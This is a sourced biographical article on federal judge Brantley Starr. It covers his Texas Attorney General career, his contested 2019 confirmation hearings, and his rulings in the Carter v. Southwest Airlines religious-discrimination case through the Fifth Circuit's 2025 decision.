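# Brantley Starr: Texas state lawyer and federal judge

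## Who is Brantley Starr, and how did he reach the top of the Texas Attorney General's office?

Brantley Starr is a United States district judge in Dallas. President Donald Trump nominated him in March 2019, and he joined the bench that August after working mostly as a lawyer for the state of Texas. People outside Texas tend to know him for two things he did in 2023. He required lawyers to certify that a human would check anything generative AI drafted for their filings, and he ordered three Southwest Airlines lawyers to attend religious-liberty training run by a conservative Christian legal group. An appeals court later blocked the training order. Starr is a nephew of Kenneth Starr, the former federal judge who investigated President Bill Clinton.

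### The courts and the state offices

A federal district court is a trial court. Its judges manage cases before trial, oversee jury selection, rule on evidence, take guilty pleas and sentence people whom juries convict. According to U.S. Courts' *Types of Federal Judges*, the president nominates district judges, the Senate confirms them, and they hold office for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them. Congress cannot cut their pay. They hear prosecutions for federal crimes, civil disputes about the Constitution or federal law, and suits between citizens of different states when enough money is at stake. The great majority of American cases begin in state courts, according to U.S. Courts' *About U.S. District Courts*.

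Starr's court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, covers 100 of the state's 254 counties and more than 96,000 square miles, including Dallas, Fort Worth, Lubbock and Amarillo. A party who loses there can appeal to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans that takes cases from Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas. Appeals judges usually sit in threes and decide whether the trial judge applied the law correctly, and their precedents bind district judges like Starr. In *NDTX Judge Starr*, the appellate attorney Jason Jordan (2021) lists tips for lawyers that he gathered from an interview with Starr. One is to argue from the plain text of a statute or contract, because the Fifth Circuit reads texts that way and is "grading" Starr's work.

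The attorney general of Texas is the state's lawyer. The office defends state laws and agencies in court, answers legal questions from officials, approves public bonds and collects child support. It also prosecutes crimes, but in most cases only when a local prosecutor asks for help, according to the Texas Attorney General's Office's *Law Clerk Program*. The solicitor general, a post Texas created in January 1999 on the model of the federal one, runs the office's appeals. No state agency or official can take a case to a higher court without the solicitor general's approval, and the solicitor general's staff argue the appeals that matter most to the state. In September 2009, shortly after Starr's time there, the staff consisted of two deputies and about a dozen assistants, according to the Texas Attorney General's Office's *Office of Solicitor General*, and in a little over ten years its lawyers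 had argued 14 times in the U.S. Supreme Court and 61 times in the Texas Supreme Court.

### Abilene, Austin and a summer in India

Starr was born in San Antonio in 1979 and grew up in Abilene, in West Texas. He earned his bachelor's degree summa cum laude from Abilene Christian University in 2001. From 1998 he held the university's Jack Pope fellowship, a public-service scholarship named for a former chief justice of Texas. Through it, he earned an interdisciplinary degree and, by Jordan's account, gained some useful mentors, including John Cornyn, then the state's attorney general. Cornyn later became a U.S. senator and was one of the two senators who interviewed Starr for a judgeship in 2017.

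Starr gave the fullest record of his next fifteen years in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Questionnaire for Judicial Nominees*, on which nominees list every job, speech and membership. He earned his law degree from the University of Texas at Austin in 2004. He was chief manuscripts editor of the student-edited *Texas Review of Law & Politics* and then, in 2003–04, its editor-in-chief. He interned for state representative Bob Hunter in the spring of 2003 and also interned at two Austin law firms.

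In the summer of 2002, while still a student, Starr interned with International Justice Mission, a Christian human-rights organization, and investigated and prosecuted bonded-labor cases in India. Bonded laborers work to pay off a debt and cannot leave until it is gone, an arrangement Starr has called "an economic form of slavery." In written answers to senators, collected in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Nomination of Brantley Starr to the United States District Court* (2019), he estimated that he and a teammate won releases in about 40 cases.

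Starr brought up the Indian cases after two senators questioned a thin answer on his questionnaire. Asked what he had done for the disadvantaged, he had listed his public service, his mentoring of law students and his help with speeches and debates at the Federalist Society. Senator Mazie Hirono asked how any of that served the disadvantaged, and Senator Chris Coons asked whether he had ever worked free of charge for poor clients. Starr replied that nominees often list such activities and that government lawyers cannot take private clients. He then cited the Indian cases and some low-income clients he had helped in private practice, whose matters never reached a court.

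### The first ten years, 2004 to 2014

Starr's first job as a lawyer was in the Attorney General's office. He started in 2004 as an assistant attorney general in the Open Records Division, which issues written decisions about public access to government information. He researched the state's transparency laws, advised legislators on them, and handled special questions for Don Willett, the deputy attorney general who oversaw that side of the office. He did not appear in court for this work, but he testified before a Texas Senate committee in April 2005, about a year after law school.

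Willett then became a justice of the Texas Supreme Court, the state's highest court for civil cases, and brought Starr along as one of his first law clerks. Starr held the job for a year, from 2005 to 2006. Clerks are usually recent graduates who research cases and help a judge prepare opinions. Starr's questionnaire and his official biography, the Federal Judicial Center's *Starr, Brantley David*, both put his job in the Attorney General's office before the clerkship. Some short biographies mistakenly put the clerkship first, which is the more common order for a young lawyer.

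In 2006 he returned to the Attorney General's office, this time as a fellow on the solicitor general's staff, a one-year post for lawyers just out of a clerkship. According to the office, today's fellows draft briefs, advise on which cases the state should appeal, help colleagues rehearse their arguments and, where possible, argue an appeal of their own. Starr stayed on as an assistant solicitor general until 2008, working under Ted Cruz and then James Ho. He worked almost entirely on appeals, in state and federal courts, and in 2007 he received a Best Brief Award from the National Association of Attorneys General.

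The people Starr worked for in these years mattered later in his career. Cruz became a senator and sat beside Cornyn at the 2017 interview. Willett and Ho became judges on the Fifth Circuit, which reviews Starr's decisions. Starr spoke at Willett's investiture in December 2018, three months before his own nomination.

He left government once, from 2008 to 2011, to work as an associate at King & Spalding, a large commercial law firm, where he was the fifth lawyer in an apparently new Austin practice. According to Jordan, he wanted to build his litigation skills. He drafted complaints, motions and appeal briefs and took part in depositions. The disputes included a failed merger between retail electricity companies and several disagreements over construction projects. People For the American Way (2019), a liberal advocacy group, correctly noted in a letter to the Senate opposing his nomination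 that he had worked for the state for all but these three of the fifteen years since law school.

Starr took a pay cut to return to the Texas Supreme Court in 2011 as staff attorney to Justice Eva Guzman. The work resembles a clerk's, but the position is permanent. Starr has credited Willett and Guzman with shaping his view that a judge should apply the law as written and explain the result in an opinion that people can follow. He gave 2014 as his departure year on his questionnaire, while SMU Dedman School of Law's *Hon. Brantley Starr* and his Federalist Society biography list 2015. The difference is minor, since his next job began in January 2015.

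By 2019 Starr had tried seven cases to a verdict or judgment, two of them before juries, all as co-counsel. He described his practice as 90 percent civil and 70 percent federal. He had worked more as an appellate lawyer and, later, a manager than as a trial lawyer, although he was heading for a trial court.

### The Federalist Society and teaching

Starr joined the Federalist Society in 2005, in about his first year of practice. The society is a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, judges and students that holds debates and talks through local chapters. In 2017 he joined the board of advisors of its Austin lawyers' chapter. He spoke to the Dallas chapter in 2016 and the Austin chapter in 2018 about the Attorney General's lawsuits against the federal government, under a title describing the federal executive branch as "post-constitutional."

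In 2019, senators asked him about his membership. Dianne Feinstein quoted the society's description of its purpose, including its complaint that a liberal orthodoxy dominates law schools, and asked him to explain it. He answered that he had not written the statement, was unfamiliar with it and could not comment on its meaning. This was a cautious reply from someone who had been a member for fourteen years and sat on a chapter's board. He acknowledged discussing his nomination in general terms with many lawyers, including people in the society. As a judge, he still speaks at its events.

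Starr has sat on the board of the *Texas Review of Law & Politics* since 2004 and became chair or co-chair of its steering committee in 2010. For years he also gave career advice to the journal's new student members. The only article he listed as his own published writing, on presidential power over immigration, appeared there in 2018.

Starr answered "None" on his questionnaire when asked what courses he had taught, though he had been a guest in a University of Texas class on the Texas Legislature each autumn from 2015 to 2017. He has since taught constitutional law as an adjunct, first at the University of Texas and then at Texas A&M and SMU in Dallas. The Federalist Society's biography describes the class as one on the origins of the Constitution.

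### The two senior posts, 2015 to 2019

Ken Paxton became attorney general in January 2015 and that month appointed Starr, then in his mid-thirties, as Deputy Attorney General for Legal Counsel. Willett had held the same job when Starr worked for him as a beginner. Most of it lay outside the courtroom. Starr managed four divisions of lawyers who advised, reviewed and approved:

- The Opinion Committee drafts the attorney general's formal answers to legal questions from the governor, agency heads, legislative committees and certain other officials. Starr helped to prepare these opinions and signed them. Paxton had issued 245 by early 2019.
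- The Open Records Division, where Starr had started out, was now producing roughly 30,000 letter rulings a year, or more than a hundred every working day.
- The Public Finance Division reviewed about 1,700 packages of bonds a year from cities, school districts, universities and other public bodies.
- The General Counsel Division advised the office's own lawyers and approved contracts when state agencies wanted to hire outside counsel.

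He also oversaw the division that awarded grants to local governments and nonprofits, and the Special Litigation Division, which handled constitutional cases. Through Special Litigation, he took part in the state's most contested lawsuits from the start.

In March 2016, Paxton chose Jeff Mateer, a lawyer who had built his career on religious-expression cases, as first assistant attorney general, the office's second-in-command. The appointment came amid a staffing shakeup, according to The Texas Tribune's *Religious Liberty Champion Joins Paxton's Team* (2016). A month later, Paxton promoted Starr to Deputy First Assistant Attorney General, directly under Mateer. Starr dated his appointment to April 2016, and the Federal Judicial Center also gives 2016. Alliance for Justice's *Brantley Starr*, a profile by another liberal group that tracks judicial nominees, gives 2015, but that is the year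 he returned to the office.

In the new post, he oversaw the civil litigation divisions, which had 300 lawyers and 30,000 cases, and the solicitor general's staff, which handled 12 U.S. Supreme Court cases between 2015 and early 2019. He was also responsible for the divisions that help local prosecutors and defend criminal convictions, a law enforcement arm of about 180 commissioned peace officers, and the unit that investigates Medicaid fraud. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Announces Judicial Nominees* put the total at nearly two dozen divisions.

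Part of Starr's job was to keep the office's legal arguments consistent. With so many lawyers in so many courtrooms, two of them could easily take opposite positions on the same point of law, and an opponent could then quote one position to rebut the other. Starr was also the office's liaison to the Texas Supreme Court, a role that included a joint arrangement in which the office contributed up to $50 million every two years to legal services for the poor.

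Besides supervising, Starr helped write and argue some of the state's largest cases against the federal government, reviewed bills for Paxton, and worked with legislators on bills that raised constitutional questions. Between March 2015 and February 2018, he testified before Texas legislative committees 26 times on behalf of the office, including 11 times in his first year back.

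## What did he do for Texas, and why did it divide the Senate?

Between 2015 and 2019, Starr worked on many of Texas's most contested legal fights, over immigration, transgender students, same-sex marriage, abortion and voting. When Trump nominated him, Democratic senators asked him to account for that work. He usually answered that the arguments belonged to his client, the Texas attorney general. That is a good answer for the court filings, but it applies to less of what he told legislators or published under his own name.

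### Immigration

Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, or DACA, is an Obama-era program that shields people from deportation if they came to the United States illegally as children. It covered about 700,000 people when Texas and its allies sued in 2018. They sued Trump administration officials because the program was still running. According to Justia's *State of Texas et al v. United States of America et al*, the plaintiffs claimed that President Obama had exceeded his constitutional authority.

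Starr listed the case first among his ten most significant for the Senate Judiciary Committee. He worked on it from the complaint onward and argued at the hearing on a preliminary injunction, which would have halted the program while the case went on. Judge Andrew Hanen found that the states would probably win but declined to halt an existing program. The case was still pending when senators questioned Starr.

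Senator Dianne Feinstein asked what evidence supported the complaint's claim that DACA had encouraged child smuggling and a "humanitarian crisis." In written answers that the Senate Judiciary Committee published, Starr replied that the complaint quoted a 2013 court opinion about a series of smuggling cases and gave more evidence over three pages. But by his own description, the judge in 2013 had blamed "various administration immigration policies," not DACA alone.

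Senator Dick Durbin asked whether Starr still wanted the program to end and, if so, whether its participants should be deported. Starr said that a client's positions are not necessarily the lawyer's and quoted Paxton's statement that any solution must come from Congress. He gave no view on what should happen to the participants.

In the second case on his list, Starr defended a Texas law aimed at sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with federal immigration enforcement. He co-led the state's team in the trial court, where he argued points of law and questioned a witness. The trial judge blocked parts of the law. The Fifth Circuit then reversed the judge on all but, in Starr's phrase, "one application of one word." Alliance for Justice objected in a letter to senators, *AFJ Opposes Brantley Starr*, that he had argued against letting local authorities decide how to use their own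 police.

### Transgender students

In 2016 the federal Justice and Education departments told schools to treat a student's gender identity as the student's sex under Title IX, the law against sex discrimination in federally funded education. Texas and 12 other states sued, arguing that the agencies had rewritten a law that only Congress could change. Starr helped draft the complaint and the injunction motion, and he supervised the trial team.

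Judge Reed O'Connor of the Northern District of Texas blocked the guidance, and the new Trump administration withdrew it before the Fifth Circuit heard the appeal. Starr told senators that the lawsuit "prevailed." That was fair in a limited sense, but the ruling was preliminary and no appeals court reviewed it.

Critics objected more to what Starr had said in the press about the statutory argument than to the argument itself. He had told a reporter that the concerns "we've always heard are related to safety." Lambda Legal (2019), a legal organization for LGBT people, called this a fearmongering trope and said he had offered no evidence. Senator Mazie Hirono asked him for evidence. Starr answered that Paxton had asked him to do the interview, that he had only reported the concerns people raised, and that the suit did not depend on safety. He therefore declined to say whether the concerns had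 any basis.

Feinstein also raised Starr's public praise in 2017 of Jeff Mateer, his immediate boss, who had called transgender children part of "Satan's plan" in a 2015 speech. Starr said he had not known of the speech. Senator Cory Booker asked whether Starr would honor a transgender person's request to be referred to in his courtroom according to their gender identity. This was one of the few questions on the subject that Starr answered without qualification, saying "Yes."

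### Same-sex marriage

The U.S. Supreme Court recognized a constitutional right to same-sex marriage in *Obergefell v. Hodges* on June 26, 2015. Two days later Paxton issued a formal opinion on whether county clerks and other officials with religious objections had to take part. Starr helped prepare the opinion and signed it. Paxton concluded that officials keep religious freedoms that "may provide for certain accommodations," depending on the facts of each case.

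Lambda Legal said the opinion defied the Supreme Court and noted that it led to an ethics investigation of Paxton. Starr had defended it on a panel, saying that state law let an objecting clerk delegate the job to others in the office. Senator Chris Coons asked whether Starr had taken part in any planning at the Attorney General's office to ensure that couples could still marry if a clerk's staff turned them away. Starr replied that clerks are elected locally and do not answer to the attorney general, and that the opinion told them how to protect their staff's beliefs while still issuing licenses. Coons also asked whether a government employee could refuse a license to an interracial couple on religious grounds. Starr did not answer yes or no, but he cited a 1983 Supreme Court case about a university that opposed interracial dating, and he promised to follow precedent.

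His name was also on a friend-of-the-court brief that Texas filed in *Pidgeon v. Turner*, supporting taxpayers who sued to stop Houston from giving benefits to the same-sex spouses of city employees. Texas argued that *Obergefell* required states to recognize same-sex marriages but did not require public employers to subsidize them "on the same terms as traditional marriages." It also urged judges to treat the *Obergefell* judgment as binding, but not every word of Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion. In 2017 the Texas Supreme Court revived the taxpayers' suit and sent it back to the trial court.

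Several senators pressed him on the brief. Starr said that the decision to file was Paxton's, that as a judge he would apply "the entirety of Obergefell," and that employee benefits fit the ordinary meaning of "subsidy" whoever the spouse is. He also said that Texas agencies had extended benefits to same-sex spouses "in accordance with" the ruling's requirement that states let same-sex couples marry on the same terms as opposite-sex couples. That statement is hard to reconcile with the brief, in which the state denied that the ruling required a public employer to extend those benefits.

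Starr testified twice for bills to protect publicly funded foster care and adoption agencies that act on religious beliefs. At the first hearing, in April 2015, he warned that existing law gave judges too much discretion because they might decide that protecting same-sex couples was important enough to override an agency's beliefs. He compared this to a judge finding a compelling interest in banning phones in cars. Lambda Legal said the comparison trivialized discrimination. It also cited a news report that Starr had described the Attorney General's office as officially neutral on the bill while giving supportive testimony. The 2015 bill failed, and a similar one became law in 2017. Asked whether he believed the government had a compelling interest in ending discrimination, Starr said his beliefs were irrelevant because he had spoken only for the office.

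### Abortion

In March 2017 Starr testified for a bill requiring hospitals and clinics to bury or cremate fetal remains. He called it a "dignity of life law," not a health regulation. The label mattered because the Supreme Court had recently struck down Texas abortion rules whose medical benefits did not justify the burden on women. Starr told senators that a dignity law needs no health justification but still cannot impose an undue burden.

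People For the American Way pointed out that a federal judge, David Ezra, had found such a burden and blocked the state's fetal-remains rules. The group also objected to a brief in which Starr defended a ban on the most common second-trimester abortion procedure, calling the procedure "brutal, gruesome, and inhumane," and to his part in the state's effort to remove Planned Parenthood from Medicaid. A trial judge had found no "scintilla of evidence" for that removal, but the group acknowledged in a footnote that the Fifth Circuit sent the case back because the judge had used the wrong standard of review. Starr declined to discuss the pending appeal over fetal remains and promised to apply *Roe v. Wade*, which was still binding in 2019.

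### Voter ID

Texas required people voting in person to show a government-issued photo ID. Opponents sued, calling the law a poll tax, an undue burden on voting, and discrimination against Black and Hispanic voters in both purpose and effect. In 2016 the full Fifth Circuit rejected the poll-tax claim and sent the question of discriminatory purpose back to the trial court. But it agreed that the law had a discriminatory effect and so violated the Voting Rights Act. Texas asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, and Starr was among the lawyers on the petition. They argued that the plaintiffs had not shown the law "prevented even a single person from voting." The Court declined to hear the case.

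Starr told Booker that his main role was the narrower one of working on a court-ordered remedy, the "reasonable impediment" affidavit. This sworn statement lets people vote without the required ID if they explain what kept them from getting one. Starr then advised the legislature as it put the affidavit into a new voter ID law in 2017. The trial judge blocked that law too, but the Fifth Circuit reversed her in 2018 and the plaintiffs did not appeal further. On his questionnaire, Starr also mentioned helping with the state's briefs and its preparation for oral argument.

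Booker pressed Starr on the voter ID law's cost to poorer voters. The petition had called the extra burden on them marginal, but a Harvard study had estimated the cost of documents, travel and waiting at roughly $75 to $175. Starr replied that his work had not involved assessing evidence from outside the case, and that the Fifth Circuit had found the law "legally permissible." The court had found this of the 2017 version, with the affidavit, but the petition had defended the original law, which the same court had found discriminatory in effect.

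### Illegal votes and a dead judge

On February 5, 2018, Starr wrote to Bryan Hughes, who chaired a Texas Senate committee on election integrity. Starr's office had made what he called "a brief investigative survey" of four of the state's 254 counties. Over two years, those counties had removed from the voter rolls 165 people who had said at jury duty that they were not citizens. Those people had previously cast 100 illegal votes. Texas Scorecard, a Texas news site, reproduced a passage in which Starr conceded that the office could not determine the scope of the problem statewide but said it appeared to be significant.

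If the figures are right, some noncitizens voted, but the figures don't support a statewide estimate because Starr neither indicated that the four counties were typical nor compared the 100 votes with the total cast. He had also written of "widespread abuse of voting assistance procedures," meaning the coercion or influencing of voters by people helping them with mail ballots. When Feinstein asked for evidence of this abuse, he cited the noncitizen figures, which concern a different problem, and the office's prosecution of 33 people for election fraud in 2018. He had written the letter only five weeks into that year. He said the evidence of coercion itself was privileged.

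The 33 prosecutions were also less serious than they sound. Election Law Blog quoted a HuffPost finding that 30 ended in diversion programs, which typically let defendants avoid a conviction by meeting set conditions.

Booker asked why Starr would advocate new legislation without knowing the size of the problem. Starr said he had not suggested any specific policy change. The office's announcement, as published by San Marcos Corridor News, said the letter discussed "additional potential measures" against mail-ballot fraud.

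Seventeen days after the letter, Starr testified before a Texas Senate committee on election security. He gave what he called a "shout out" to a voter in Starr County, on the Mexican border, a retired judge who was born in 1930 and died in May 2010. According to KRGV's *Starr Co. Election Fraud Case Reveals Votes Cast by Those Deceased*, Starr said that "to the best of our knowledge" the man had voted three times since 2010. Starr did not name him, but the local television station identified him as Blas Chapa.

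In late March the county's lawyers wrote to the Attorney General's office that the claim was "patently false." They attached the voting records of Chapa's son and grandson, who have the same name, and suggested that the office had confused the men with him. For *Starr Co. Fighting Dead Voter Allegations*, KRGV obtained state and county records showing that Judge Chapa last voted in March 2010, two months before he died. The records still listed him as an active voter eight years later, so the county had failed to remove him from its rolls, even though nobody had voted in his name.

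Feinstein asked Starr for his evidence. He said it was a criminal complaint that had arrived shortly before the hearing, too late to investigate fully, and that the office had decided to tell the committee about it anyway. He said he had made clear that the allegation was new and that "there is important work to be done." Investigators later concluded that someone had used a different dead person's ballot, and they made an arrest. The office told the Texas committee about the result after the arrest, on January 31, 2019. That was eleven months after the hearing and ten months after the county sent its records.

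Alliance for Justice said that reports of false testimony raised concerns about Starr's "veracity." The records show that the claim was wrong but not that Starr knew it was, and the phrase "to the best of our knowledge" counts in his favor. The delay in correcting the claim is harder to excuse, because the county had given the office a simple explanation within weeks and the office did not need to wait for an arrest in another case.

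That case was weaker than it looked when Starr cited it to senators. The Texas Attorney General's Office said in *AG Paxton's Election Fraud Unit Arrests Starr County Woman* that the defendant had voted by mail in the March 2016 Democratic primary using the identity of a woman who had been dead for nine years. A state laboratory then found that DNA on the envelope was not the defendant's. According to the local news report *Attorney* (2019), her lawyer also argued that an investigator had told the grand jury about another possible suspect.

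Prosecutors negotiated a deal to dismiss the charges, but it collapsed after the defense accused them of misconduct. The judge rejected the accusation and left the case set for trial that November, according to KRGV's *Judge Denies Request to Dismiss Starr Co. Illegal Voting Case*. The defense had asked why the state charged only one person when it had the names of more than 30 dead people on the county's rolls. Investigators answered that hers was the only case in which someone had cast a ballot. All this came out after the Senate voted on Starr.

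### Whose arguments were they?

Starr told the committee that an advocate must advance any reasonable argument for the client, while a judge serves only the law. Asked how he would decide a question no court had settled, he gave an order of steps:

1. Look for binding precedent from the Supreme Court or the Fifth Circuit.
2. If there is none, look for persuasive rulings from other federal appeals courts.
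3. Failing that, read the text for the original public meaning of its words, that is, what they meant to ordinary readers when the law passed.
4. If the text is unclear, examine its context, such as earlier versions of the law or Congress's use of the same terms elsewhere.
5. If doubt remains, apply the canons of interpretation, the conventional rules courts use for reading statutes.

He would also consult legislative history, the record of a bill's passage, when a statute was ambiguous, because precedent allows it. He would consider a ruling's policy effects only in a few settings where courts already do so, such as injunctions. When asked whether he was an originalist or a textualist, he accepted neither label and repeated that he would follow precedent. He wrote that a lower court may "never" depart from the Supreme Court.

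The method is conventional for a trial judge, and it limits the influence of personal views. It limits them least when precedent doesn't settle the question or the facts are in dispute, which is also when district judges have the most freedom.

One of Starr's own ten cases supports the defense that he was representing a client. As a young lawyer in the solicitor general's office, he helped defend the University of Texas's use of race in admissions, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2016 over the dissents of Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Thomas and Alito. That work doesn't show that Starr favored affirmative action, and the DACA complaint doesn't show his personal view of DACA either. Lambda Legal claimed that his record showed "animus" toward LGBT people, but it relied largely on his work for Texas, which isn't enough to establish a motive.

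People For the American Way made a better point in stressing that he chose to return to the office under Paxton. A lawyer can reasonably join an office without sharing all its positions, but a senior deputy who stays for four years is not in the same position as a junior lawyer who takes whatever case comes. The defense also doesn't cover accuracy, because although the office may have decided to mention the dead judge, Starr himself vouched for the claim.

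In his 2018 law review article, *Executive Power over Immigration*, Starr wrote that President Trump's travel ban, which applied mainly to people from several Muslim-majority countries, was "a facially neutral order" that "did not discriminate." He also wrote that a president cannot attach new conditions to federal grants by executive order when Congress chose not to, a limit that applies to Republican presidents too. Coons asked whether Trump's campaign call to keep Muslims out of the country was relevant to the ban, and Durbin asked whether the statement about grants was correct. Starr responded to both by citing Supreme Court cases and promising to follow them. He had not written the article for a client, so he could have explained his own thinking on this subject without breaching anyone's confidence.

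### The nomination

Starr applied for a judgeship in February 2017, but the two Texas senators did not send his name to the White House until 2018. Trump announced the nomination on March 8, 2019. In a statement from the Texas Attorney General's Office, Paxton called Starr "a trusted legal advisor" with a record of "professionalism and integrity." Paxton knew Starr's work closely, though he was also praising his own deputy. By the office's count, Starr was the eighth of its current and former staff whom Trump had nominated as judges, and four of those nominees had already joined the Fifth Circuit.

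The hearing took place on April 10, less than a month after the nomination formally reached the Senate. People For the American Way complained that this left no time for the American Bar Association, which rates nominees' qualifications, to finish its review. Written questions followed a week later. Starr said that the Justice Department had commented on his draft answers, that he had made minor changes, and that every answer was his own.

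The committee, which had 12 Republicans and 10 Democrats, approved him by 12 votes to 10 on May 9. The Senate voted 51–37 on July 30 to end debate and 51–39 the next day to confirm him. In another statement from the Texas Attorney General's Office, Paxton praised Starr's "exceptional judgment and character." Starr received his commission on August 6, 2019. He had promised the committee to step aside from any case he had worked on and, for a time, from every case in which the Attorney General's office represented a party.

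## How has he ruled as a federal judge?

Starr's best-known case is *Carter v. Southwest Airlines*, a religious discrimination suit by a flight attendant whom the airline fired over her messages about abortion. The suit was almost two years old when he joined the bench, and Judge Karen Gren Scholer had already decided the first motions to dismiss, according to Justia's *Carter v. Transport Workers Union of America Local 556*. Starr presided over the 2022 trial and wrote the injunction and contempt order that followed. The Fifth Circuit upheld most of the verdict but threw out the injunction and the sanctions.

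### The messages and the firing

Charlene Carter had worked for Southwest since 1996. She is a Christian who believes that abortion takes a human life. She had quit her union, Local 556 of the Transport Workers Union, but still had to pay it fees. From 2015, she campaigned online against its president, Audrey Stone.

In January 2017, union members in Washington for a union-sponsored meeting joined the Women's March, and the union publicized their participation. Carter took this as union support for abortion. On February 14, she sent Stone private Facebook messages containing videos of aborted fetuses and a photograph of women in costumes depicting female genitalia, according to the Fifth Circuit judge Edith Brown Clement (2025) in *Carter v. Local 556, Transport Workers Union of America*. Carter accused the union of supporting murder, called Stone despicable and said she looked forward to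 seeing Stone lose her position. She also posted the fetus videos on her own public page.

Stone reported Carter. Stone later said that she opened the videos while waiting to board a flight, then left the boarding area and cried. Southwest's employee relations staff decided that the abortion videos were offensive but did not break the harassment policy, while the costume photograph did. The airline fired Carter on March 14, citing its rules on bullying and social media. It then offered to reduce the penalty to a 30-day suspension if she signed a last-chance agreement. She refused, and an arbitrator ruled that Southwest had just cause to fire her. Clement noted that the airline never tried to accommodate Carter's religious expression.

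### The trial and the judgment

Carter sued the airline and the union under Title VII and the Railway Labor Act, which also governs labor relations at airlines. In May 2022 Starr denied all three parties' requests to win without a trial. He found real disputes about why Southwest fired Carter and why Stone reported her, and he declined to let the arbitrator's findings settle them. Clement later wrote in a footnote that the arbitration arguably should have ended the Title VII claims before trial, but neither defendant made that argument on appeal, so the appeals court did not decide it.

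After the trial began, the union asked to add a defense that accommodating Carter would have been an undue hardship. Starr refused "out of consistency," because he had also turned down a late request from Carter to seek punitive damages under the Railway Labor Act. The Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal, noting that the union had five years to raise the defense.

In July the jury awarded Carter more than $5 million, Shepherd (2022) reported in *Airline Employee Wins Verdict Over Anti-Abortion Speech*. The conservative outlet TheBlaze, in *Bags fly free with Southwest. But free speech didn't fly at all*, put Southwest's share at $4.15 million and the union's at $950,000. Starr reduced the total to about $800,000 to fit federal limits on damages, Koenig (2023) reported for the Associated Press.

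In December Starr ordered Southwest to take Carter back with full seniority and benefits. He also issued a permanent injunction that protected every Southwest flight attendant. It barred the airline and the union from discriminating over religious beliefs and practices, including those concerning abortion or expressed on social media, and required reasonable accommodation. He told each defendant to inform flight attendants that, under Title VII, it "may not discriminate" on religious grounds.

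### "May not" and "does not"

On December 20, 2022, Southwest e-mailed its flight attendants that the court had "ordered us to inform you that Southwest does not discriminate" over religion. The union kept the court's wording, "may not," in its notice. The same day, Southwest circulated a memo calling Carter's conduct "inappropriate, harassing, and offensive" and reminding staff to follow its policies. Carter asked Starr to hold the airline in contempt.

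Southwest at first called the change of verb "a distinction without a difference." It conceded in April 2023 that the notice was wrong, but only after Starr had scheduled a hearing and voiced concern. Starr ruled on August 7 in a 29-page order in *Carter v. Transport Workers Union of America Local 556* (2023).

Civil contempt has three elements: a court order was in force, it required particular conduct, and the party did not comply. Only compliance was seriously in dispute. Starr found that the notice failed in four ways:

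- It did not mention Title VII, so flight attendants could not tell that federal law, and not just company policy, protected them.
- It conveyed no prohibition. "May not" denies permission, while "does not" only describes behavior.
- By attributing the sentence to the court, it suggested that Starr himself thought Southwest did not discriminate, although a jury had just found that it had.
- Read beside the memo, it implied that Southwest could still discipline people who behaved online as Carter had.

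The lawyer who drafted the notice testified that "does" was more direct and closer to how Southwest talks about discrimination. Starr answered that the company's policy says it "does not *tolerate*" discrimination, and that "tolerate" conveys the prohibition that the notice lacked. Southwest also argued that he had never prescribed exact words. He agreed, and listed four other phrasings that would have satisfied him. He concluded that the airline had acted willfully, based partly on privileged documents that he discussed in a confidential addendum.

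### Why Alliance Defending Freedom?

Carter asked for legal fees, a fine in the "high six figures," a corrected notice and religious-liberty training. Southwest had already agreed to pay reasonable fees. Starr refused to impose the fine because a flat fine that a party cannot avoid by obeying is a criminal penalty. He dictated a corrected notice word for word but left out the apology and the admissions Carter wanted. Southwest objected that the notice was compelled speech. Starr assumed that the strictest First Amendment test applied and held that the notice passed it because it included only what flight attendants needed to know.

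He also ordered three in-house lawyers, whom he considered responsible for the communications, to take at least eight hours of training. He reasoned that a corrected notice would not be enough because Southwest could still send another memo undercutting it. For the same reason, he barred the airline from sending the notice until the lawyers had finished the training.

Alliance Defending Freedom (ADF), a conservative Christian legal organization, was to provide the training. Starr noted that it offers such training free. ADF had recently agreed to train three professors accused of discriminating against a student over social media posts and messages that included religious views. Like Southwest, the professors had allegedly relied on their institution's policies. Starr also cited ADF's role in *Masterpiece Cakeshop*, the Supreme Court case it won for a Colorado baker.

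The comparison with the professors was loose because their session was to be about the First Amendment, which restrains government bodies, while Southwest is a private company whose duty to Carter came from Title VII. Starr explained why ADF knew about religious speech, but not why an employment law course from a less contested source would have been worse.

Critics quoted by Koenig also complained that a judge who thought training necessary should have found a less polarizing group. The order set off a debate among legal scholars. The Federalist Society published a more sympathetic account, stressing that Southwest had warned staff to follow the same policies it had used to fire Carter. Carter's side argued that the class would not harm the lawyers, according to Law360's case timeline, *Carter v. Transport Workers Union of America Local 556*.

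Starr refused to suspend the order while Southwest appealed, and set a new training deadline of September 26. He wrote that a delay would hurt "the flight attendants who still don't know the truth" about the injunction protecting them, HR Dive reported. That was a fair concern, but he had added to the delay himself by postponing the corrected notice until after the training. The Fifth Circuit paused the order a day before the deadline. On June 7, 2024, it suspended the order for the rest of the appeal.

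### The Fifth Circuit's decision, claim by claim

Clement wrote for a panel of three judges on May 8, 2025. The results were mixed:

| Issue | In the trial court | On appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII: Southwest fired Carter for her religious beliefs | Jury found for Carter | Reversed |
| Title VII: Southwest fired her for a religious practice and failed to accommodate it | Jury found for Carter | Upheld |
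| Title VII claims against the union | Jury found for Carter | Upheld |
| Railway Labor Act: retaliation by Southwest | Jury found for Carter | Reversed |
| Railway Labor Act: interference by Southwest | Dismissed in 2019 by Judge Scholer | Dismissal upheld |
| Railway Labor Act claims against the union | Jury found for Carter | Upheld |
| Permanent injunction | Issued by Starr | Vacated and sent back |

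The split between belief and practice comes from Title VII's definition of religion. The law covers "all aspects of religious observance and practice, as well as belief," but does not protect an observance or practice that the employer cannot reasonably accommodate without undue hardship. Employers have no such defense when they punish a belief. An employee who says she was fired for a belief must therefore show that the belief itself, apart from anything she did about it, was a motive.

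Carter argued that any religious motive was enough. Clement answered with an earlier case about a Sikh employee who lost her job for bringing a ceremonial sword to work. On Carter's reading, that employee could have won just by showing that the sword was religious, and the employer could never have argued that accommodating it was too great a burden.

Clement found too little evidence that Southwest had fired Carter for her beliefs. Many Southwest employees shared Carter's views, including a labor relations manager who took part in the investigation. Carter pointed to a colleague who had kept her job after posting in support of the Women's March, but had not shown that the colleague had sent hostile messages to a coworker, had the same supervisor or had a similar disciplinary history.

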